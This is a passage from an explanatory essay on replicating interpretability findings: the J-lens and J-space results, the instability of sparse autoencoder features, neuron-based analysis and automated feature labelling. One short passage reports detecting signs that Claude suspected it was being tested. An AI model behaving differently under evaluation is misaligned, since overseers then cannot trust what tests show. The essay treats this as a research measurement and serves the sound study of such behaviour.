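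This test was partly independent. The team wrote its own code, used a different model, Qwen, and built new question sets suited to its abilities. But the team also had an advance draft from Anthropic and followed the paper's evaluation designs, so a flaw in those designs could affect both sets of results. Nanda also already suspected that models had something like a J-space. Still, the team reported its failures openly and looked for a simpler explanation of an apparent success, which Blondlot's supporters seldom did.

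Nanda is also encouraged by how quickly the team found something new. On ambiguous sentences, the lens returned Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean", and suppressing them made Qwen less likely to recognize a pun or continue a rhyme. The team calls these results preliminary. Productivity is weak evidence for a method in any case, since Becquerel published a run of papers on N-rays, which do not exist.

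Another attempt shares less with Anthropic. *JLence* is a personal software project whose author wrote the method from scratch, following a blog post, and ran it on four small Qwen and Gemma models. It lists five of six findings as reproduced, all except selectivity. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer about the language of a passage, but it also made the model continue the passage in French.

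Even the successes in *JLence* need careful interpretation. Swapping "France" for "China" was not supposed to change answers about Germany. It didn't in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but in a Gemma model with 9 billion, it made Beijing the most likely answer for Germany's capital, with a probability of 72%. The swap had apparently replaced something closer to "European country" than "France".

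The evidence for a distinct band of workspace layers is also mixed. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens vectors fall into clear early, middle and late blocks of layers, and Gurnee and colleagues place the workspace in the middle block. They note that the boundaries are more gradual in some models, and that measuring only some of the layers makes them look sharper than they are. Nanda's team found two or three overlapping bands in the middle of Qwen. The consciousness researcher Erik Hoel reports in his Intrinsic Perspective essay *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* that someone at the AI company Prime Intellect ran Anthropic's code on a range of open models and found no sharp three-part structure. Hoel does not want to rely too heavily on this analysis, which is early and not his own. But together these results count against the idea that language models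 in general have a sharply bounded workspace.

None of these tests checks a claim about Claude. Even if every one had failed, Claude might still have a J-space that smaller models lack. Success in all of them would have supported claim (c) and shown that the method does not depend on Anthropic's code.

### Does the method guarantee its own results?

The J-lens picks out directions that make a model more likely to say particular words. Gurnee and colleagues report that these directions have unusual influence over what the model says and does, but this should not be surprising, because the J-lens selects directions for their influence on what the model says.

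Patrick Butlin and three other researchers who study possible consciousness in AI raise a version of this objection in their invited response. Gurnee and colleagues report that later layers amplify J-lens vectors unusually strongly, by a factor of about ten, and take this as a sign that the model broadcasts J-space content widely. Butlin and colleagues reply that the lens should be expected to find directions with large internal effects, even if each has its effect in a different way. But they think nobody could have predicted that the same vectors would have all the other properties too, so they do not consider the whole paper trivial.

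Hoel goes further, arguing that if a theory equates consciousness with information that a system can report, and researchers look for it by measuring what the system can report, no result could count against the theory. Hoel also points out that the logit lens, an even more direct measure of what a model is about to say, captures much of the same structure. Gurnee and colleagues exclude the last few layers from the workspace because the readings there mostly match the next word, a judgment they themselves call "somewhat post-hoc".

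Hoel's target is a theory of consciousness, but the objection matters for any claim about features. It is stronger for some of the reported properties than for others:

- **Report.** The method almost guarantees this one. Gurnee and colleagues say that they expected some relationship between the lens and what the model says by construction.
- **Broadcast.** The method may explain much of this. The team compared J-lens vectors with the output directions of single neurons and with SAE features, but did not choose either group for its influence on later layers. A fairer comparison would use directions with equally strong effects that do not correspond to words.
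- **Reasoning.** Making a lens involves no information about how many legs an ant has. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that swapping "spider" for "ant" will change 8 to 6.
- **Selectivity.** If anything, directions chosen for their influence on the output should affect every task. The method does not explain why Claude carried on in Spanish.

Gurnee and colleagues also ran tests that rely less on the lens. In one, they used concepts that a question implies but does not name, such as China. To find a direction for China without the lens, they averaged Claude's activations over prompts that hinted at China in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the concepts in the test. They split this direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Over 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, about as often as swapping J-lens vectors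 did. Swapping the remainder, which was much larger, worked only 28% of the time. When they also stopped the remainder from affecting the J-space part, the figure fell to 6%.

This is a good answer to the worry that the lens invents the concepts, but a less complete answer to the worry about selection. The team still used the lens to divide the direction in two, and the lens may favor whichever part affects the output more.

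A test with arithmetic avoids that problem. For the prompt (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed Claude Opus 4.5 arriving at 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. The team then tried to change these numbers without using the lens. They took the average activation for prompts where the first sum came to some other value, subtracted the average for prompts where it came to 21, and added the difference to a single layer. This changed the final answer only at around 71% of the way through the model, where the lens had shown 21. The same procedure worked for 42 at around 79%, and for 49 only in the last few layers. Nanda thinks this rules out many of the ways the original result could be spurious.

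The boundary of the workspace has similar support. The researchers blended the inputs for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as they changed the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it switched sharply between them. The workspace had also seemed to begin there in the J-lens readings, but this measurement did not use the lens.

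How much one method can corroborate another depends on what they have in common. Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with verbalizers on signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. Given one moment that the verbalizers had flagged and one they had not, the J-lens scored the flagged moment higher 85% of the time. Nanda takes this as some corroboration, but expects the two tools to be correlated because both rely on how the model represents words.

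These experiments repeat the work on the same model with different methods, so they can test claim (b). They make it unlikely that the J-lens results on reasoning are only a product of the lens, but the same team ran all of them.

### The experimenters' regress

A failed replication can be hard to interpret. The sociologist Harry Collins studied this problem in the 1970s by following a dispute about gravitational waves. The physicist Joseph Weber had reported detecting the waves with large aluminium bars, but other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. Either their detectors were not good enough or Weber's signal was not real. To judge whether a detector was good enough, physicists had to know whether there were waves to find, but they needed a good detector to find that out. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress.

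Supporters of N-rays blamed failures to see the rays on lack of practice. This argument was circular in the same way, because the proof that someone had practiced enough would be that they saw the rays. The defense had some plausibility, since seeing in near-darkness takes time and varies between people, but it could explain away any failure, including Wood's.

The failed tests of the J-lens have prompted similar explanations. Nanda attributes the poetry and arithmetic failures to a possible mistake by the team or to Qwen's weaker abilities. *JLence* attributes the selectivity failure to the small size of the models and to a simpler way of removing the J-space. Each explanation is plausible. Qwen 3.6 27B is weaker than Claude, and new code often contains mistakes. But if these explanations can always be given, no failure on an open model can count against the J-lens.

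Sceptics can reason in a circle too. Someone who doubts the J-space can treat every failure as a refutation and every success as a product of the method. The Prime Intellect analysis could contain mistakes as easily as Nanda's, and a sceptic who accepts it without checking applies a double standard.

These failures are especially hard to interpret because the researchers changed two things at once. A success with new code on a new model is more convincing because it rules out more sources of error, but a failure could come from either change. Running the failed arithmetic prompts through Anthropic's own demonstration on the same Qwen model would help identify the cause. If Anthropic's code recovered the intermediate results, the fault was probably in the replication. If it did not, a mistake in the team's code would be a less likely explanation.

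### How a positive control breaks the circle

A positive control runs the same analysis on a case where the effect is known to be present. It tests the instrument without assuming the answer to the disputed question. For N-rays, someone could have dimmed the glowing screen by a known amount, at times the visiting observer could not predict. If the visitor noticed changes smaller than those Blondlot claimed, poor eyesight could no longer explain why the visitor saw no N-rays. If the visitor missed large changes, the failure to see N-rays would be very little evidence against them.

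A positive control has to resemble the disputed effect. Weber's critics tested their detectors by sending small electrical pulses into the bars, and their signal processing detected these pulses better than Weber's did. Weber could still reply that real gravitational waves might produce a signal of a different shape. Collins concluded that accepting the pulses as a substitute was a judgment that the experiment alone could not force on anyone. A positive control therefore leaves some room for argument, but it replaces a vague complaint about someone's skill with a specific question about whether two signals are alike.

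Some of the work on the J-lens already includes such controls. *JLence*, for example, checked its code against cases with known answers before looking for any features. Replacing J with the identity matrix should turn the J-lens into the logit lens, and the results matched exactly. The calculated effects of small changes also agreed with directly measured ones to within about 2%. A mistake in calculating the lens is therefore unlikely to explain the failure on selectivity. These checks do not show whether the paper's method of removing the J-space works, so the part of the failure that depends on that method is harder to interpret.

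Gurnee and colleagues used a positive control for this purpose. They wanted to show that Claude can do many simple tasks without its J-space, but a removal procedure that did nothing would have given the same result. So they first applied the procedure to questions that require several steps, where earlier experiments had shown that the J-space matters. The strongest version reduced Claude's accuracy from almost perfect to near zero. The same procedure hardly affected Claude's ability to judge whether a text was positive or negative, and the control makes that result stronger evidence that Claude can do this task without its J-space.

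The arithmetic failure on Qwen could be investigated in the same way, in three steps:

1. Check that Qwen can solve the sums without writing anything down. If it cannot, the test says nothing about the lens.
2. Look for the intermediate result without the lens, using differences between average activations as Anthropic did with Claude. If changing 21 to another number at some layer changes the final answer accordingly, Qwen represents the intermediate result there and uses it.
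3. Apply the J-lens at that layer. If it still does not return 21, the lens has missed something that is known to be present.

A failure at step 3 would be evidence against the lens, at least for Qwen, and a weaker model could not explain it. A failure at step 2 would be harder to interpret, because Qwen might solve the sum another way or represent the number in a form that average differences do not capture. Researchers can get a more certain positive control by training a known trait into a model, although a planted trait may be easier to find than one that arose naturally.

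The most informative negative result on Qwen so far is the one for multi-step recall, because Nanda's team had a comparison that could distinguish two explanations. It shows that a successful J-lens swap is not enough, in any model, to establish that the model reasoned in steps, though it does not show that Claude works the same way as Qwen.

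## Features that change with the seed, the method or the analyst

Anyone who computes a J-lens for the same model from the same passages should get the same result, because the method only takes averages. Training an SAE, however, starts from random numbers that depend on a setting called the seed, so two people with the same model and data can end up with different dictionaries. They also have to choose the size of the dictionary and how many entries can be active at once. If a feature appears under one set of choices but not another, it is unclear whether it is still a fact about the model.

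### What counts as an analysis-dependent result

A result is analysis-dependent if it changes with a choice that should not matter if the claim is true. For example, the claim "This SAE, trained from seed 1, has an entry for legal citations" remains true even if an SAE trained from seed 2 has no such entry. But "The model represents legal citations as a single feature" is a claim about the model, so it should not depend on the seed used to train the SAE, which is a separate network.

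A result that depends on the analysis may still be true, since one analysis can detect something real that another misses. A stable result can also be false, as when Mascart, Blondlot and two others agreed closely on the positions of N-rays, which do not exist.

Several descriptions of the same thing can be equally correct. A walker can say that a hill is 3 km east and 4 km north, or that it is 5 km away on a bearing of 37 degrees. The first description doesn't mean that the hill itself has an eastern part and a northern part.

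### Two dictionaries that fit the same data

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses colors and shapes to explain how this problem arises with SAEs. A smaller version of the example is easy to work out by hand.

Suppose a model's inputs are only red or blue circles and squares, and its activation has four numbers, for red, blue, circle and square. A blue square gives (0, 1, 0, 1). A dictionary could have an entry for each color and each shape, so that a blue square activates two entries, or an entry for each combination of color and shape, so that it activates only one.

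SAE training usually fixes the length of every dictionary direction at 1. The blue-square direction is therefore (0, 0.71, 0, 0.71), and it needs a strength of 1.41 to reproduce the activation. With the offset at zero, the two dictionaries compare as follows:

| | Dictionary of parts | Dictionary of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | red, blue, circle, square | red circle, red square, blue circle, blue square |
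| Active for a blue square | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of strengths | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.41 |
| Training objective | 2λ | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries reproduce the activations perfectly, so only the sparsity penalty separates them, and the dictionary of combinations scores better for any λ above zero. It would also score better in an SAE that keeps the k largest strengths instead of penalizing them, if k were 1. If k were 2, the dictionaries would tie, and the seed could determine which one training produced.

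An intervention would not settle the matter either. Removing "blue" and adding "red" turns (0, 1, 0, 1) into (1, 0, 0, 1). Removing "blue square" and adding "red square" makes the same change, so the model's output will not differ. To find out whether the model treats a blue square as one thing or two, a researcher would have to study how later layers use the activation.

### Changing only the seed

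Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the seed matters. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 entries, on Pythia 160M, a small open model, and gave both the same text in the same order.

The order of entries in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair each entry in one dictionary with a different entry in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. Each entry has two lists of numbers, one for detecting the feature and one for adding it to the reconstruction. They counted a pair as a match only if both lists gave the same pairing, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

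By this standard, only 42% of entries had a match. For the larger Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight.

Some unmatched entries looked convincing. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting which texts would activate it, against an average of 0.72 for all entries. But the entry paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. A good description is therefore little evidence that a second run would find the same feature.

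A shared seed can also make agreement between separate training runs look more impressive than it is, because the runs are less independent than they appear. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's team that all the Gemma Scope dictionaries started from the same seed. Another group had used these dictionaries to match features between neighboring layers of Gemma 2, and Paulo and Belrose think that group's success probably depended on the shared seed.

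SAEs with a penalty on the sum of strengths agreed more across seeds than SAEs that keep only the k largest strengths. The example of colors and shapes suggests one possible reason, which is that the penalty breaks the tie between the dictionaries the same way every time, whereas a fixed k can leave them equally good. In that case the agreement would come from the penalty, and even a hundred seeds that all produced an entry for blue squares wouldn't show that the model treats a blue square as one thing.

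### Changing the size of the dictionary

Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries. They added entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time. An entry contained information that the smaller dictionary lacked if it improved the reconstruction, and duplicated something already there if it made the reconstruction worse.

The larger dictionaries had entries of both kinds. Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in the 768-entry dictionary. One of these 657 responded to the phrase "make sure", and the entries most similar to it in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity with it of only about 0.3.

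Larger dictionaries also seemed to merge features. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, with only 2,304 entries, on the 49,152 directions in a large dictionary. The second SAE broke down an entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

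This is good evidence that many entries are not basic units, but their parts may not be basic either, because the second SAE also depends on a chosen size and sparsity. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the original directions, so something specific to Einstein may remain. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task.

### Unstable features within a stable subspace

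When a feature does not reappear, the SAE may have missed that region of the activation space, or it may have represented the same region with different directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*.

A subspace contains every point that combinations of a given set of directions can produce. On a flat plane, for example, combinations of directions at 0 and 90 degrees can produce every point, but so can combinations of directions at 40 and 130 degrees. Two SAEs could therefore recover the same plane without having any direction in common.

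Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries and 64 active at a time. For each entry in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had an entry with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

The unstable entries mattered less individually. They were active less often, so the team removed four times as many of them as stable entries to make the comparison fair. This still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Many unstable entries responded to superficial patterns: 39% of their descriptions contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable entries.

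The unstable directions also clustered in a subspace that was much the same in every run. The main directions of that subspace in one SAE described the unstable entries of other SAEs well, even though individual entries rarely matched.

The team then tested whether this explanation could work by building artificial data with 80 features that had their own directions and 20 that were squeezed into a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the entries for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding many features into a few dimensions is enough to make them unstable, though Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

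The subspace in GPT-2 was far larger than a plane, with around 60% as many dimensions as the whole activation space by the team's measure. Two subspaces of that size would overlap a good deal by chance, and neither could stand for a single concept.

Measured stability also depends on the analyst's choices. With a cosine threshold of 0.7, two directions can be about 45 degrees apart and still count as matching, and a stricter threshold would count fewer features as stable. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the directions used for reconstruction, while Paulo and Belrose also compared the lists used for detection. Neither 52% nor 42% measures the share of features that are real.

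### Can more data or a cheaper test help?

More training data makes features more reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with an SAE trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features with a close match rose from 2% to 17% to 29%. SAEs trained on far less data reconstructed nearly as well as the 500-million-token SAE, so reconstruction is a poor guide to whether individual features have stopped changing.

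These figures may overstate agreement between seeds. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched entries have the same number in both dictionaries, 2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other. The numbering is arbitrary, so this would be extremely unlikely unless the runs began from the same random numbers. One of these pairs had a similarity below 0.2 and quite different descriptions, so the algorithm may have matched its entries because of similarity left over from their shared starting values.

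Training on more data doesn't always remove the instability either. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same features under certain conditions, one of which is that all the best solutions contain the same features. The example of colors and shapes doesn't meet this condition when k is 2, because two different dictionaries are equally good however many shapes the SAE is trained on. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, the unstable share fell at first but leveled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

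The choice of k, the number of entries active at a time, can matter even more. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on Pythia 70M with three seeds at each of three values of k. The share of entries that reappeared in both of the other runs was 64% at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and only 3% at k = 256. At k = 256, most entries were almost never active, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

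Lim and colleagues also looked for a way to identify stable features from a single run. Features with close neighbors in the dictionary reappeared across seeds more often than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, reasoning that training should have to recover isolated directions whatever the seed. Given one stable and one unstable feature, a measure of this crowding ranked the stable one higher 82% of the time, and six simple measures together did so 87% of the time.

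A feature in a crowded area might match the wrong neighbor, so the team compared when the features were active. Matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was close to zero.

This could be useful to outsiders who have one published dictionary and cannot afford to train more. But it only predicts whether another seed would give the same result, so it cannot detect an error that occurs with every seed.

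### Should researchers return to neurons?

A model's own neurons (here, the units inside each layer's MLP block) do not depend on a dictionary's seed. Everyone who studies neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B can record the same values.

Researchers moved away from analyzing neurons because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2026, several groups argued that this had been a mistake. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features do, so tracing how a model reaches an answer may not require a learned dictionary.

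In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, blaming the apparent mess on weak tools and design flaws in early models. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image model. Cammarata reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the model's architecture, with no change in its size or training data.

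Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But the model, the tools and the definition of success all changed, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from better tools.

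Tools can mislead researchers. A neuron that responded to the Titanic seemed to have several unrelated jobs because the tool analyzed only the preceding text, but the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Other cases depend more on judgment. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as natural growth, but someone looking for a connection after the fact can often find one. Cammarata also acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation must be for researchers to ignore it and on what they count as one thing.

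A month later, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more technical study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few specialized sub-networks called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers also wrote descriptions of neurons and gave them to a judge model, which distinguished text that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but random text makes this an easy test. In a harder test, simulating a neuron from its description reversed 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing it.

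Outsiders have already tested part of this work. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the increase in error to 2.9%. Within a family, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 38% to 22% while the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token, which is a lot to explain even if each neuron is easy to understand.

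The share also depends on what researchers count. Tigges and colleagues kept about 8% of the neurons in the chosen experts, but they also left another expert, which is always on, untouched. Including that expert raises the share to about 18%. In two other models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model assigns tokens to experts. Neither result refutes Goodfire, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% claim.

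Further support for neurons came from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellows program that looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. Neuron 2760, for example, adds "John" for prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel, though these inputs have little in common. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. However, they used the J-lens to interpret these contributions, so any fault in the lens could affect this result too.

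There is still a case for learned dictionaries. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons are related to the fact, but a researcher still needs a way to group them, which a dictionary can provide. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several meanings, and their clearest results concern strong activations. Learned tools can also perform better in safety work. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, though neurons steer a model's behavior about as well as trained methods do.

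Hu and colleagues suggest treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. They point out that in the prefrontal cortex, researchers can still decode information about a task after excluding every neuron that responds selectively to it. Finding readable neurons therefore does not show that the computation depends on them individually. Neurons do have an advantage for replication, because outsiders can start from the same units, but the prompts, thresholds and labels still vary. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) emphasizes that safety researchers care most about unexpected situations, which a convenient set of prompts may not include.

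### Seventy teams and one dataset

Researchers can reach different conclusions from the same data. The best-known demonstration is a brain-imaging study, *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2020). Seventy teams received the same scans of 108 people making risky decisions, and each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether a particular brain region was active. No two teams analyzed the data in exactly the same way.

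The commentary *The Failure of Blobology* lists the teams' answers to nine questions. For one question, 84% of the teams said yes, and for some others only 6% did. For five of the nine, between 22% and 37% said yes. At 37%, two teams picked at random would disagree nearly half the time. A reader who saw only one team's paper could not have known how much the teams disagreed.

Such disagreement can arise without bias or incompetence. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* describes a similar exercise in social science, in which 71 teams tested one hypothesis on the same data. About a quarter of their estimates were significantly negative and 17% significantly positive. The researchers' expertise and prior beliefs did not explain the differences.

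Analysts can also agree. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, which used light to measure brain activity, at least 80% of teams agreed on five of seven hypotheses about the participants as a group. Agreement tended to be higher when earlier research strongly supported the answer, perhaps because the signals were clearer or because the teams knew what to expect.

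Interpretability researchers have at least as many choices. They pick a layer, a dictionary type and size, a sparsity setting, a seed, prompts and a threshold for success. Three options for each of these seven choices would give 2,187 possible analyses. Interventions do not remove this freedom. Hu and colleagues note that activation patching results can depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt and measure the effect.

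Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, cite the 70-team study as a warning for their own field. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives. They also stress identifiability, or whether the data could single out one explanation, which activations alone could not do for the colored shapes.

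### Which claims survive

Some claims do not depend on the choice of dictionary. Both dictionaries of colored shapes preserve the difference between red and blue, so either one supports the claim that the activation contains this information. If changing the activation from blue to red also changes the model's answer, that result holds with either dictionary.

A claim about a subspace can hold even when the individual features in it do not replicate. Researchers might find the same small subspace with several SAEs and show that removing it impairs a particular ability. This would be evidence about the model, but it would not justify naming each direction in the subspace separately. Such a claim is more informative when the subspace is smaller.

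A claim about one named feature needs more support. If a "legal citations" feature appears in one dictionary but not in others trained from different seeds, it may still be a useful label for a pattern in the activations, but it is not good evidence that the model has a separate unit for legal citations. If the feature reappears, the next step is to change the dictionary size and the sparsity rule, because changing only the seed would not reveal a bias that comes from either.

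Claims that a model lacks a feature are the most vulnerable, because any single SAE misses features that other seeds or larger dictionaries find. Paulo and Belrose describe an early hope that researchers could list every feature in a model and so verify, for example, that "a model will never lie". If a list from one SAE had no entry for lying, that would be very weak evidence that the model cannot lie.

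## How much one confirming judge adds

Most SAE dictionaries are too large for people to label by hand, so researchers usually have language models write and check the labels. They often report the resulting scores as evidence that the features are interpretable.

### How automated labeling works

Suppose a dictionary entry responds to phrases such as "2000 kg of steel" and "10 tons of wheat". The standard procedure has four steps:

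1. Researchers run a large collection of text through the model, record how strongly the entry responds, and keep the passages with the strongest responses.
2. A language model, the explainer, reads these passages and writes a label, such as "units of measurement".
3. A language model, the scorer, reads the label and a set of passages without seeing the activations. It predicts which passages or tokens activate the entry.
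4. A program compares the predictions with the recorded activations and calculates a score.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used an early version of this procedure in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. GPT-4 wrote a label for each feature. GPT-3.5 then used the label to predict the feature's activation on every token in ten other fragments of web text, five that strongly activated the feature and five picked at random. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

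*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes two simpler tests. In detection, the scorer predicts whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, researchers mark some of the tokens, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. A label that names the right words but ignores their context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

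If a scorer accepts 9 of 10 activating passages and rejects 8 of 10 non-activating ones, its balanced accuracy is the average of 90% and 80%, or 85%. Guessing would give 50%. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 75% for detection and 76% for fuzzing.

One model often does both step 2 and step 3. In *Group-SAE* (2024), Gemini 2.0 Flash was both explainer and scorer, and in *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet was both. Cunningham and colleagues used two models from the same family. They chose GPT-3.5 as the scorer because scoring required probabilities that OpenAI's public interface provided for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4.

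Using the same model for these steps is a limited problem, because step 4 compares the predictions with recorded activations. But it could still raise the score of a vague label. If the explainer uses "formal language" to mean legal contracts, the same model may interpret the label that way when it acts as the scorer, while another reader would not.

The same dictionary selects the passages in step 1 and supplies the right answers in step 4. A high score is therefore evidence about the dictionary entry, but not about whether the model uses it.

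### What a judge's "yes" is worth

Suppose a judge examines 100 real features, which respond to the concept in their label, and 100 artifacts, which do not. The judge says yes to 95 of the real features and 90 of the artifacts. Of the 185 that received a yes, 95 are real, or 51%, compared with 50% of the original 200.

A second judge also confirms 95 of the real features but only 10 of the artifacts, so 95 of the 105 confirmed features, or about 90%, are real.

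The general rule uses odds, the probability that the feature is real divided by the probability that it is an artifact:

odds after a "yes" = odds before × (chance of "yes" if real ÷ chance of "yes" if an artifact)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Starting from even odds, it gives these results:

| Judge | "Yes" to real features | "Yes" to artifacts | Likelihood ratio of a "yes" | Probability real after "yes" | Probability real after "no" |
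|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% | 33% |
| Discriminating | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 90% | 5% |
| Always says yes | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% | Never says no |

The first two judges recognize real features equally well, so the difference between them comes entirely from their false-alarm rates, the share of artifacts each one accepts. Testing them only on real features would not reveal that difference.

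A judge who always says yes leaves the odds that a finding is true unchanged, no matter how many times you ask. If Blondlot's assistant confirmed every observation, as the legend goes, his agreement was no evidence for them, whether or not he was honest.

The probability that a feature is real after a "yes" also depends on how many candidates are real to begin with. If only one in ten is, a "yes" from the discriminating judge raises the probability from 10% to about 51%. The starting share could be this low when researchers search through thousands of dictionary entries for one that seems to match a concept.

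### How a wrong label can score well

The false-alarm rate of an automated scorer depends heavily on the test passages. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that responds to two unrelated things, Socrates and Los Angeles, and is active on only 0.01% of tokens. The explainer labels it "Socrates". If the test passages come from random text, they will probably mention neither. For example, 20 passages of 32 tokens each have about a 94% chance of containing no activation. The scorer then predicts no activation in any passage and gets a perfect score, as it would with almost any label for something rare.

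Most pipelines avoid this by including passages that activate the feature. But those passages cannot reveal cases where the feature should have responded and did not. Suppose a "watermelon" feature responds to only half of all mentions of watermelons. The activating passages all mention watermelons, and random passages almost never do. A scorer with the label "watermelon" will get nearly every answer right.

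Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such gaps. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a feature, without a label for the feature, and asked it to write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

They applied this test to a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million entries. Of the 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 (2%) responded to a fifth or fewer. Most features with good labels therefore also passed this test. However, the team had already excluded about 79% of the sampled features for being rare or not responding reliably to shortened passages, and the rate among those features could be different.

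Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 entries to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Larger dictionaries tend to get better label scores, so someone who looked only at those scores would miss the drop in sensitivity.

The new passages might have been poor imitations. To check, Tian and colleagues mixed 62 passages that had failed to activate their feature with 24 that had activated it and 16 written for unrelated features. Annotators who did not know which was which rated 79% of the failed passages "indistinguishable" from the feature's usual examples, compared with 83% of those that had activated it. They rated all 16 unrelated passages as unrelated or only weakly related. The positive and negative controls and blind judges make this a much stronger test than asking someone whether the passages look right.

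Zhang and Wang found a different problem, using a stricter test of labels. The scorer must use only a feature's label to order three passages, one each from the low, middle and high range of the feature's activations. Guessing would succeed one time in six. They tested more than 600 SAEs and paid special attention to dominant features, the quarter of entries with the largest share of total activation.

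Scorers ordered the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for dominant features, which contribute most to the reconstruction, and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, and two of the seven types of SAE did not clearly show it. But it suggests that labels are slightly less reliable for dominant features, perhaps because more of them mix several meanings. An average over the whole dictionary weights every feature equally, so it doesn't show this difference.

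The result probably does not come from one model's quirks. On six SAEs, Zhang and Wang paired each of two explainers with each of two scorers, and the average gap remained. They also trained 210 SAEs on artificial data with known concepts, so they needed no language model as a judge. Dominant features were again less likely to stay within a single concept.

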